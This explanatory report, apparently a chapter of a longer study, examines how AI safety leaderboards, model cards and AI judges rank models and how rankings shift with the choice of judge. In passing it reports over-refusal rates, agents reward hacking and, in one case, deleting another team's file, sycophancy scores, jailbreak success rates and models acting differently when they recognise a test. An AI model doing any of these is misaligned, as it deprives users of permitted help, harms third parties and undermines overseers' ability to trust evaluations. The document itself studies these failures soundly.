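In the joint tests, people checked the AI judge's verdicts in every language, but public safety leaderboards, which rank dozens of models at once, usually leave the verdicts to AI judges. An early example is *HELM Safety*, for which Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran 24 models through five existing tests because each developer had been reporting results on its own selection of tests. On one of the five, an automated classifier labels each answer safe or unsafe. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* page now lists that test as saturated, meaning scores have risen too high to separate the best models.

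Two new leaderboards appeared on 1 December 2026, from the testing companies Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan. Both measure safety, not preference.

### How the Artificial Analysis Safety Index works

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that covered 56 models at launch and combines five tests. Four are adapted from public benchmarks: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse when users try common tricks to get around a refusal.

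Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones about the same kinds of harm. A model that refused everything would win if only refusals counted, so the index also rewards answering the harmless requests, though less. In its simplest form, such a score is

score = w × (share of harmful requests refused) + (1 − w) × (share of harmless requests answered)

where w is more than one half. The choice of w can decide which model ranks higher. *FORTRESS* (2025), the paper behind one of the five tests, gives each model a risk score for harmful requests and an over-refusal score for harmless ones, both out of 100. The table subtracts each score from 100 and combines the results with two different weights. Risk scores are not refusal rates, so these are not the scores that the Safety Index would give.

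| Model | Avoiding risk | Answering harmless requests | Combined, w = 0.5 | Combined, w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.9 | 78.2 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| o1 | 78.3 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7 | 98.6 | 66.2 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.0 | 99.9 | 60.9 | 41.4 |

OpenAI's o1 ranks first if the weight w is below about 0.69, and Claude ranks first if it is higher, even though the answers and verdicts are the same. Whoever sets w decides how many unnecessary refusals are worth one prevented harm, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

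A judge, human or automated, also has to decide whether an answer is a refusal. Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the API, the connection through which other software reaches the model. There is little to judge when a company's filter blocks the request. If the model writes its own reply, a judge has to recognise the refusal in the text, and with this many answers the judge is normally an AI. Scale AI says a panel of AI judges checks each answer in the original FORTRESS against criteria written for that prompt. The adapted version may use a different judge.

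In the joint test, the AI judge and the French annotators disagreed more often about whether a model had refused than about whether its answer was acceptable. Refusals can be hard to recognise because some models refuse and then help anyway.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers. This shows what a determined attacker could get from each model. A company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own safety filter could find that the models rank differently.

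A ranking based on refusals also measures only part of what people mean by safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found three separate factors behind the scores. Two of these were how strictly a model refuses and how truthful it is, so a model can rank high on refusal and low on truthfulness.

### Harms that nearly everyone condemns

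The first version of the index covers "near universally condemned" harms with no legitimate use. Its scope includes cyberattacks, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. It plans to add them later.

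This choice should make the ranking depend less on who judges the answers. Two pools of raters can reverse a ranking if they set different thresholds for severity or weigh kinds of harm differently. Both differences are less likely when every harmful request seeks something like a nerve agent. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, people in eight countries agreed most about the most and least severe kinds of content.

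But judges who agree that a request is harmful can still disagree about whether an answer to it is harmful. For example, a model might explain in general terms how a weapon works but leave out the quantities, and judges can differ over whether that counts as help. Some harms on the list are also open to dispute. Countries in the same survey differed widely over depictions of self-injury, although a picture of self-injury is not the same as instructions for it. The harmless half of the test also requires judgment, because someone has to decide which questions about poisons or malware a model should answer.

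The index omits the subjects on which this report's human raters differed most. In DIVE, the differences between ethnic groups were largest for biased images, and the Singapore challenge was entirely about stereotypes. A high place on the index is therefore evidence that a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing too many harmless ones, but not that it avoids insulting a religious minority or flattering a user into a bad decision.

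In the Future of Life Institute's similarly named *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of reviewers grades companies instead of models' answers.

### Gray Swan's separate results for each hazard

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models did worst on a newly launched tracker. The description matches Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan presents results separately for each hazard, so readers don't have to accept anyone's weighting of the hazards. Three of its newest reports include the following results.

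| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The misuse figures are the chance that one attempt breaks through a model's safeguards. Reward hacking means cheating on a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. The three models rank in the same order on all three tests, but Astra and Sol are so close on chemical misuse that a slightly different judge might reverse them.

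*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the reward-hacking test, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using. Reward-hacking rates ranged from 0.8% for Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's weights are closed, so the headline about open models does not hold for every hazard.

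A judge can often check cheating against a fact, such as whether a file is gone. Judgments of other hazards on the tracker depend more on opinion. Gray Swan gives Gemini 4 Hydrogen 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulative design), but raters could differ considerably over whether a response is flattering or just polite.

Gray Swan also runs public red-teaming contests. In the latest, which included 24 models, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Counting successes per attempt keeps a model from ranking worse just because it was attacked more often, though differences in the attackers' skill can still affect the order.

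The research group FAR.AI instead ranks models by how much it would cost to break their safeguards reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

### Twelve wordings of one judge's instructions

Each of these leaderboards relies on a single set of verdicts, so none can show whether another judge would have produced the same order. Zhang came closer by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the same answers under 12 sets of instructions. Six sets told the judge to assess each claim in an answer separately, and the other six asked for one overall verdict. Half of each group also told the judge that it was an expert. Zhang wrote three versions of each combination.

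| Model | Lowest harmful-answer rate | Highest harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |

A developer could therefore report that DeepSeek V3 gave harmful answers to about one request in eight or to more than one in three, without changing the answers, the judge or the definition of harm. Most of the variation came from the phrasing of the judge's instructions. Versions meant to be equivalent still changed a model's harmful-answer rate by up to 10.8 percentage points on average, compared with 13.4 points across all 12 versions. The third version was the strictest in every combination. It described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", while the first used "senior AI safety evaluator".

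The models' order changed much less than their rates did (mean tau 0.89). DeepSeek V3 was always last. MiniMax M2 was first under 11 of the 12 wordings and tied for first with GPT-4.1 under the other. Only two of the 15 pairs of models ever switched order, and both included Claude Sonnet 4.6, paired with GLM-5 in one and Kimi K2.5 in the other.

Both pairs include the judge model itself. When the judge assessed claims one by one, it always rated Claude's answers as safer than GLM-5's, by 2 to 7 points. When it gave an overall verdict, the two were nearly level. The instructions therefore changed the gap between these two models as well as the judge's strictness. Zhang has no human labels to show which gap is closer to what people would have found.

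Zhang also tested how much the ranking depended on the choice of requests by redrawing the 400 requests at random 1,000 times. A pair of models counted as reversed if any two of the 12 wordings produced different orders for it. This is a demanding test, since one wording that differs from the other 11 is enough. GLM-5 and Claude reversed in 84% of the redraws, Kimi and Claude in 68%, and GPT-4.1 and Kimi in 56%. The paper describes both ends of the ranking as stable, but its figures support this only for DeepSeek, because GPT-4.1 and MiniMax reversed in 52% of the redraws.

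Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test but, by a rough calculation, account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the average rate moved. Judges can easily differ over whether a close paraphrase of a song infringes copyright. The rate for chemical and biological requests moved by only 4.3 points, and the rate for cybercrime by 3.5. These smaller shifts support Artificial Analysis's decision to start with less contested harms, although they could still reorder models as close as Astra and Sol.

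In a second experiment, Zhang divided the 12 wordings among three judges, and the mean tau fell to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs out of 15. GLM-5 flagged 14.2% of answers, compared with 7.9% for Claude and 8.6% for MiniMax, but GLM-5 had received all the strict third versions. Claude had flagged about 17% with those versions in the first experiment, so GLM-5 was probably the more lenient of the two. Anyone who compares leaderboards with different judges and different instructions could likewise mistake an effect of the instructions for a difference between the judges.

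### Two judges on 15,822 answers

Results on a Bengali benchmark seem much more stable. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 18 models on 879 harmful prompts that varied in language and style. Requests phrased as a formal newspaper investigation succeeded 17 percentage points more often than those phrased as a casual message. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the answers into refusals, answers about law or policy only, partly harmful answers and fully harmful ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged all 15,822 answers again.

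Claude counted 53.6% of the answers as partly or fully harmful, and Gemini counted 50.0%. The two rankings of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.981. Like Kendall's tau, Spearman's measure is 1 for identical rankings, but it is based on how many places each model moves:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared moves) / (n³ − n)

With 18 models, a correlation of 0.981 means that the squared changes in rank add up to 18, as they would if every model swapped places with a neighbour. In that case, nine of the 153 pairs would be reversed, the most this correlation allows, and tau would be 0.88. The true tau could be a little higher, but the result may be no more stable than Zhang's 0.89. The figures 0.981 and 0.89 look further apart than they are because the two studies used different measures.

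The Bengali ranking was also less likely to change under a new judge because its scores were more spread out. They ranged from 3.9% to 89.5%, with neighbouring models about 5 points apart on average. On EuroSafeAI's Alignment Index, by contrast, the models in third to 13th place score between 70 and 76 out of 100, so a change of judge that moved each score by a point or two could rearrange most of them.

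Islam and colleagues also excluded contested subjects, including blasphemy, criticism of the political opposition, sex work and questions about LGBTQ people. They included only acts that are illegal in Bangladesh or that people there condemn whatever their politics or religion. Two judges that agree about acid attacks and child marriage might disagree about the excluded subjects.

A third judge, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4, flagged 15.4% of the answers, while Claude flagged 54%. Llama Guard's agreement with Claude was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.014 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The figures imply that Claude flagged only about 56% of the answers that Llama Guard flagged, close to Claude's overall rate. Islam and colleagues attribute the difference to a higher threshold, since Claude rated a similar share of answers as fully harmful. But if Llama Guard had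 flagged only the worst of the answers that Claude flagged, kappa would have been about 0.27. Judges that differ this much could rank the models differently.

### Whose judgment does an AI judge reproduce?

Two AI judges can agree closely with each other without matching human raters. In an early comparison with people, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024, *Annotation alignment*) had five language models rate the 350 DICES conversations, which 112 people had also rated. GPT-4 did best. Its ratings correlated at 0.59 with the share of people who called each conversation unsafe, compared with 0.51 for the typical individual rater.

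Replacing one random rater with GPT-4 would therefore have moved a leaderboard slightly closer to the average opinion. But three random raters did better than GPT-4, with a correlation of 0.72. When the researchers split the raters into two halves, the halves correlated at 0.95, so most of the gap between GPT-4 and the average came from GPT-4 rather than from noise in the human ratings.

GPT-4 was more lenient than people about advice and stricter about prejudice. It rated 27 conversations safe that most people called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given seemingly harmless advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. It rated 21 conversations unsafe that most people accepted, and 15 of these contained a stereotype that people did not find harmful or a neutral reply to a hateful remark. A model that readily gives advice would therefore score better with GPT-4 as judge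 than with these raters, and a model that responds neutrally to hateful users would score worse.

Other AI judges don't necessarily share this pattern, since they differ from one another as people do. In the comparison of judges across harm categories, Claude Haiku marked most advice in regulated fields as unsafe.

Movva and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups than with others. They compared its correlation with each of ten groups, defined by race and gender, with its correlation with random groups of the same size. None of the ten differed clearly from the random groups, but the correlation for a random group the size of the Latina group could fall anywhere from 0.44 to 0.64, so the comparison would have missed a real difference of several hundredths. Agreement with GPT-4 also varied about as much among people within a single group as among people in the whole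 sample.

Finally, they described the rating task to GPT-4 and asked it which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe. Its answers were no better than chance. The groups were small, so their measured differences were partly noise that no judge could have predicted. Even so, the result doesn't support replacing a varied pool of raters with one AI judge that predicts each group's view.

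In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion with a benchmark called Demo-SafetyBench. It attaches a demographic description, such as a young Asian woman with a college education, to prompts from DICES. Three language models then rate how unsafe each prompt is for that description. The ratings were highly consistent (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and varied little with the description (0.12). The researchers take this as evidence that safety evaluation can be cheap and robust across demographic groups.

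No people took part in the rating, so the figures show only that the AI raters were consistent. A judge that ignored the description would also be consistent, and its ratings would hardly vary between groups. Black and White raters in DICES differed widely over the reply about the lynching tree, so a judge that reproduced their views would rate it differently for each group. The AI raters also saw only prompts, whereas a safety ranking depends on models' answers. Many of the benchmark's 43,050 entries may be copies of the same conversations with different descriptions attached, since 43,050 is exactly the number of ratings originally collected for DICES-350 (350 conversations times 123 raters).

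### When the judge knows the user's circumstances

An AI judge normally assumes an average user. In *Safe for Whom?*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, a model answers a question about getting in shape with ordinary advice on diet and exercise. The advice suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without a profile and then with one.

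| Subject and information given to the judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, no profile | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Health, low vulnerability | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Health, medium vulnerability | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Health, high vulnerability | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Money, no profile | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Money, low vulnerability | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Money, medium vulnerability | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
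| Money, high vulnerability | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

For the most vulnerable users, the scores fell by about two points, from safe to somewhat unsafe. The order of the models stayed the same except for one tie. A ranking without user profiles would have put these three models in the right order by this judge's standards, but it would have greatly overstated how safe they all were for vulnerable users.

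Three models with similar scores are a weak test of whether a ranking changes when the judge knows the user's circumstances. If a model first asks about a user's health, its score might drop only slightly when the judge sees a worrying profile, and it could then overtake a rival that gives everyone the same advice. The order might also have stayed the same because the judge, o3, consistently overrates the top-ranked GPT-5, which has the same developer. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of doctors or financial advisers, partly because such ratings are hard to obtain. In a second experiment, they added details about the user to the questions. This did not fully close the gap between scores given with and without the user's profile, even when professionals had chosen the details.

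### Shared blind spots

A second AI judge cannot reveal an error that both judges make. Suppose two judges both accept harmful answers that open with a warning, as the AI judge in the joint test often did:

| | Harmful answers with a warning | Harmful answers without one | Flagged by each AI judge | Flagged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Model B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

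The two judges agree on every answer and rank A as safer, while people rank B as safer. Adding a third judge that misses the same problems would make the result look more reliable without making it more accurate.

In the Bengali study, Claude and Gemini had a kappa of 0.79 with each other. On a sample of 300 answers, Claude's kappa with two native speakers was 0.67 and 0.56, and the speakers' kappa with each other was 0.59. By this measure, Claude agreed with each speaker about as much as the speakers agreed with each other. But the AI judges agreed with each other more than the speakers did, so some of the judges' agreement probably reflects what the two models have in common rather than what Bengali speakers think.

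The sample is also too small to show whether people would have ranked the 18 models in the same order. It contains about 17 answers per model, so a harmful-answer rate near 50% has a standard error of 12 percentage points. Two speakers, one of them an author of the study, could not represent the range of opinion in Bangladesh even with a larger sample. The correlation of 0.981 is good evidence that Gemini would rank these models much as Claude does, but how Bangladeshis would rank them remains unknown.

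## Human safety comparisons in model cards

Outside organisations run the safety leaderboards, but developers also publish their own comparisons when they release a model. These appear in the model card, or system card, where the developer reports its tests. The developer usually chooses the prompts, sets the standard and picks the judges, so readers need to know who the judges were before applying the result to other people. All the comparisons below measure safety rather than preference.

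### How Meta ranked Llama 2

Meta published an early and unusually frank comparison in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). It tested its chat model against rivals including ChatGPT, Falcon, MPT and Vicuna, using 1,351 single prompts and 623 longer conversations intended to provoke harmful answers. Three people rated each answer from 1 (a severe safety violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful). An answer counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or a 2.

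Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than those of the other models. ChatGPT and Falcon had the next lowest rates, followed by MPT and Vicuna. Touvron and colleagues warn repeatedly that the result depends on a limited set of prompts, subjective guidelines and subjective raters. They add that the content standards were probably biased towards Llama 2-Chat. Meta had trained it on answers that annotators judged safest under the company's own guidelines, whereas the other models were trained under different rules.

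The standards didn't favour Llama 2-Chat on medical, financial and legal advice, where it did relatively badly, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". Raters who don't care about disclaimers would have flagged fewer of those answers.

Falcon's safety rank depended on how Meta summarised the ratings. Its violation rate was close to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, but its average score was much lower. Falcon tended to reply in a sentence or two, which made harmful content less likely, and raters gave many of its answers a 3, meaning safe but unhelpful. It also did much worse in longer conversations, so a test with more of them would have lowered its rank.

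Touvron and colleagues report high agreement among the raters, from 0.70 to 0.95 depending on the batch and 0.92 on average for Llama 2-Chat. They used a statistic called Gwet's AC, which in its simplest form is

AC = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is 2f(1 − f) and f is the share of answers flagged. Suppose two raters ignore the answers and each flag a random 4% of them. They will agree on 92.3% of answers, the formula puts chance agreement at only 7.7%, and their AC is 0.92. If they flag a random 30%, it is 0.28. Meta used a version for graded scales, so the match with its own 0.92 is partly coincidence. But the example shows that agreement can look high simply because violations are rare, and Meta's raters did agree less on batches from models with many violations, such as Vicuna. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the raters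 shared a view of what is unsafe.

The Llama 2 paper's abstract suggests that Llama 2-Chat may be "a suitable substitute for closed-source models", based on human evaluations of helpfulness and safety. The safety evidence shows only that raters applying Meta's standards to mostly English prompts flagged relatively few of its answers. The description of the test omits the number of raters and where they lived.

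### Three other raters

*Do-Not-Answer* (2023) provides an outside check, with different prompts and three different annotators. The annotators separately judged six models' answers to 939 prompts, then settled disagreements through discussion.

| Model | Harmful answers out of 939 |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 14 |
| Claude | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 23 |
| Vicuna | 52 |
| ChatGLM2 | 85 |

Both studies rank Llama 2, ChatGPT and Vicuna in the same order. Three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six, but the gaps here are fairly wide. Even the smallest, between Llama 2 and ChatGPT, is about 2.7 standard errors if the answers are treated as independent. Meta's ranking of these three models therefore seems to hold beyond its own raters and prompts, though adding three annotators does not test it with a varied pool of raters.

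Llama 2's caution probably helped, because a model that refuses most risky requests leaves raters little to disagree about, whatever their standards. But such a model can also refuse harmless requests. Touvron and colleagues trained versions with different amounts of safety data and gave them 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. The versions refused between 15% and 27% of them.

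Meta reported both kinds of failure for its next generation of models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Tested without a separate safety filter, the 405-billion-parameter model had a significantly lower violation rate than a competing open model but refused more harmless requests. As on the Artificial Analysis index, which model ranks higher overall depends on how much weight needless refusals are given.

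### Twenty-five security experts compare GPT-5 and o3

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a comparison between gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, and the older o3. The 25 red teamers had backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security. Each wrote to both models at once, without knowing which was which, and tried to obtain information useful for planning a violent attack. They asked about weapons and the security of sensitive sites, often posing as an authority or as someone with a legitimate safety need. Throughout each conversation, they judged which model's replies were safer.

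The red teamers judged gpt-5-thinking safer in 65.1% of comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 63.7% to 66.5%. OpenAI adjusted the ratings "by conversation and user", presumably to stop long conversations and prolific raters from dominating, but doesn't explain how. Nor does it give the number of comparisons. If they were independent, an interval this narrow would require about

0.651 × 0.349 / (0.014 / 1.96)² ≈ 4,450 comparisons

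or 178 per person. But 178 verdicts from one person are not 178 independent opinions. If the experts' individual win rates typically differed from the average by 10 percentage points, the margin of error for experts of this kind would be about 4 points instead of 1.4. That would still leave gpt-5-thinking well ahead.

OpenAI overstates the effect by calling it large. It reports a Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions, of 0.61. The usual benchmarks are 0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. OpenAI compares the 65.1% win rate with the 34.9% loss rate, which counts the same difference twice because each loss is a win for the other side. Comparing the win rate with an even split gives an h of about 0.31.

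A win rate also doesn't show how dangerous either model was. Gpt-5-thinking could have won 65% of the time whether both models gave attackers useful help in most conversations or neither gave much help. OpenAI attributes the result partly to the amount of detail in the replies and partly to a training method called safe completions, which teaches models to give as much help as the safety policy allows, where the older method taught them either to help fully or to refuse.

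OpenAI's wording is fairly careful, since it describes gpt-5-thinking as "perceived" to be safer. The result supports the claim that 25 security professionals usually judged the model's answers safer on violent requests they wrote themselves. OpenAI discloses their professions but not their countries or the languages they used. It doesn't report how much the raters agreed with each other, and probably couldn't have measured this, since each person seems to have judged only their own conversations.

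A second group of experts reached a similar conclusion about a wider range of harms. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had more than 70 security and safety specialists test gpt-5-thinking, and used software to generate almost a million more adversarial conversations. The specialists judged the model safer than o3 on content such as hate speech and violence, and on what OpenAI calls frontier harms, such as malware and help with dangerous weapons. OpenAI reports no advantage over o3 on harms to users' mental wellbeing, and Microsoft found that the model's responses to some people in distress could be improved. The system card gives no scores for these judgments.

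### Where AI graders took over

OpenAI used AI graders instead of people to judge the answers to most requests for forbidden content. In one test, it combined harmful requests with known jailbreaks, and the graders checked whether the answers broke OpenAI's policy. The table gives harmful-answer rates calculated from the published scores.

| Type of request | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
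|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 1.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 3.9% |

The graders put gpt-5-thinking ahead of o3 in every row, as the security experts did for attack planning. Two very different kinds of judge therefore agree on the order of these two models, at least for violence. The faster gpt-5-main and its predecessor GPT-4o scored nearly the same, with GPT-4o slightly ahead in three of the four rows.

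A harder test, based on conversations resembling real use, separated those two more clearly. Gpt-5-main did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with crime, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. Graders flagged 27.6% of the answers on threatening hate from o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and OpenAI says gpt-5-main performed similarly. As in the earlier hypothetical example of insults and medical failures, the ranking depends on how much weight people give each kind of harm. Someone who cares mostly about help with crime could reasonably call gpt-5-main the safer model, while someone more worried about threats against minorities could choose GPT-4o.

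After the automated graders found the decline, OpenAI's researchers read the answers about sexual exploitation and concluded that they broke the policy but were of low severity. That may be right, but severity is what strict and lenient raters disagree about, and here the developer's own staff judged it.

OpenAI compared a different grader, which checks factual claims for hallucinations, with humans who checked the same claims. The humans agreed with the grader 75% of the time, and OpenAI's manual review suggested that it was better at finding errors than they were. The account of the forbidden-content tests includes no such comparison, although raters have more room to disagree about hate than about facts.

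### What newer cards disclose about the judges

Google DeepMind is the most explicit about having no human raters. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* states that the listed results of safety tests during development come from automated evaluations, "not human evaluation or red teaming", and refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for the evaluation approach. The scores are changes in percentage points relative to another model, which makes them hard to interpret on their own. An improvement of 2 points could mean that the harmful-answer rate fell from 3% to 1%, or from 32% to 30%.

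In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from human red teaming. It also reports fewer unnecessary refusals. People supplied some of the attacks, but OpenAI doesn't specify in the summary who or what judged the replies, so the human red teaming isn't evidence that people rated them.

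Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests. It now warns that finding no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Unlike Meta's 2023 caveats, which were about raters and guidelines, OpenAI's discussion is about settings, monitoring and models that realise they are being tested. It doesn't state whose standard of harm the tests applied.

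Anthropic also relies on automated judgments for some of its main comparisons. In June 2026 it reported that an automated assessment had found little misaligned behaviour, such as deception or cooperation with misuse, in Claude Mythos 5, about the same amount as in Claude Opus 4.8. It expected the same of Claude Fable 5 because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors, which share one model, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards added to Fable. The two would tie in a test of the model without safeguards, but Fable should rank as safer in a test of what users receive.

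The Mythos 5.2 system card includes a ranking that ordinary human raters could hardly have produced. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed transcripts of simulated situations, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model had recognised a test and acted on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more: 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 are so close that a different cutoff might reverse their order.

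These figures also matter for comparisons judged by people. If one model recognises tests more often than another and behaves better when it does, its test answers will look safer to any pool of raters than its answers in ordinary use would. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so readers can't correct for it.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is more useful because it reports by subject where the model got worse. Opus 5.5 answered single requests harmlessly slightly less often than Opus 5, and the decline was mainly on illegal drugs. In longer conversations it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. The summary doesn't identify who or what judged the answers, but readers can decide how much each subject matters to them. On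 this evidence, a biosecurity official might prefer Opus 5.5, while a dissident worried about government surveillance might prefer Opus 5.

### Which harms need experts?

There is a good case for letting a small group of experts judge safety. Most people can't tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and a confident but dangerous answer may look harmless to them. Experts can also learn a written policy and apply it consistently, whereas untrained raters each use their own definition of harm.

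The Llama 2 and GPT-5 comparisons each had only part of this advantage. Meta's raters followed written guidelines. OpenAI asked its red teamers which answers they thought were safer and encouraged them to use their own expertise and judgment, so the GPT-5 result benefits from the raters' knowledge, but not obviously from a shared standard.

When harm depends on technical facts, using expert raters removes much of the worry that another population would judge the responses differently. A chemist in Nairobi and one in Oslo should usually agree on whether a recipe would produce a poison, even if the public in their countries would react differently to the request. Experts should also usually agree on whether malware works or a dose of a drug is lethal. If other equally knowledgeable experts would reach the same verdict, 25 of them can be enough to rank two models that differ widely in safety.

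Even here, the public and the experts may be judging different things. Safe completions make this more likely because they replace some refusals with partial answers. Suppose two models each receive 100 requests about violent attacks:

| | Refusals | General answers without usable details | Usable instructions | Flagged by experts | Flagged by people who want a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
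| Older model | 85 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Newer model | 60 | 35 | 5 | 5 | 40 |

Experts who flag only usable instructions rank the newer model as safer, while people who think a chatbot should never discuss such a request rank the older one as safer. The experts are right about which model gives attackers more help, which is what matters for preventing attacks. But that doesn't make someone wrong to object to the conversation itself, for example because it treats the murder of people like them as an ordinary topic.

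Experts also test for what they know to look for, and their skill in judging answers doesn't make up for questions they fail to ask. Red teamers with careers in American building security may never think to ask about acid attacks, which the Bengali benchmark covers. If they work only in English, they will miss weaknesses in other languages, such as the one the joint test found in Japanese.

The expertise needed to judge medical advice is often local. OpenAI's health tests include cases, each validated by at least two physicians, that check whether a model adjusts its advice for local diseases, standard treatments and access to care. Using doctors as raters makes sense because patients may not notice that a model has recommended the wrong drug. But a doctor in Boston may not notice that a clinic in rural Malawi can't obtain the right drug, which is a reason to recruit doctors who know the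 places where people will use the model.

Expert judgment is much less decisive when the harm lies in how an answer treats people. Many Singaporeans without special training could have spotted the stereotypes in the Singapore exercise's story about three prisoners. A small pool of experts often leaves out the people who have the relevant knowledge of such harms.

Someone has to decide what goes into a written policy, so having one doesn't solve this problem. Trained raters were stricter than ordinary raters in DICES but more lenient about many biased images in DIVE, so a fixed adjustment can't convert experts' judgments into the public's.

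Assessing emotional dependence on a chatbot takes both clinical expertise and value judgements. Clinicians are better placed than most users to recognise a dangerous reply to someone in crisis, and OpenAI was consulting clinicians and specialists in human-computer interaction when it published the GPT-5 card. The PRISM-X participants liked chatbots that act like a friend, but whether such a chatbot is harming a lonely adult depends partly on what makes a good life.

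## How an audit can test a ranking on other raters

Most safety comparisons in model cards and on leaderboards depend on one pool of raters or one AI judge. Anyone who has the models' saved answers can check such a comparison by having other people rate the same answers. This doesn't require running the models again, so a regulator, a hospital or a university could do it.

### The steps

1. Name the population that the claim is about, such as adults in the Philippines who will use a health chatbot. Decide in advance which pairs of models matter and what result will count as a reversal.
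2. Choose prompts that represent what those people will ask, collect every model's answers and save them unchanged. If red teamers write the prompts, give them the same number of tries on each model.
3. Recruit at least two pools, one like the pool behind the original claim and one from the named population. Use several recruitment platforms if possible, since the platform seems to have mattered about as much as the country in DICES.
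4. Show both pools the same answers with the same instructions, and hide the models' names and any earlier verdicts. Have each rater judge both models' answers to a prompt, so that the rater's strictness cancels out.
5. Estimate each model's harmful-answer rate in each pool, with a margin of error that covers the choice of raters as well as the choice of prompts.
6. For each pair of models, report the probability that the two pools rank them in opposite orders.

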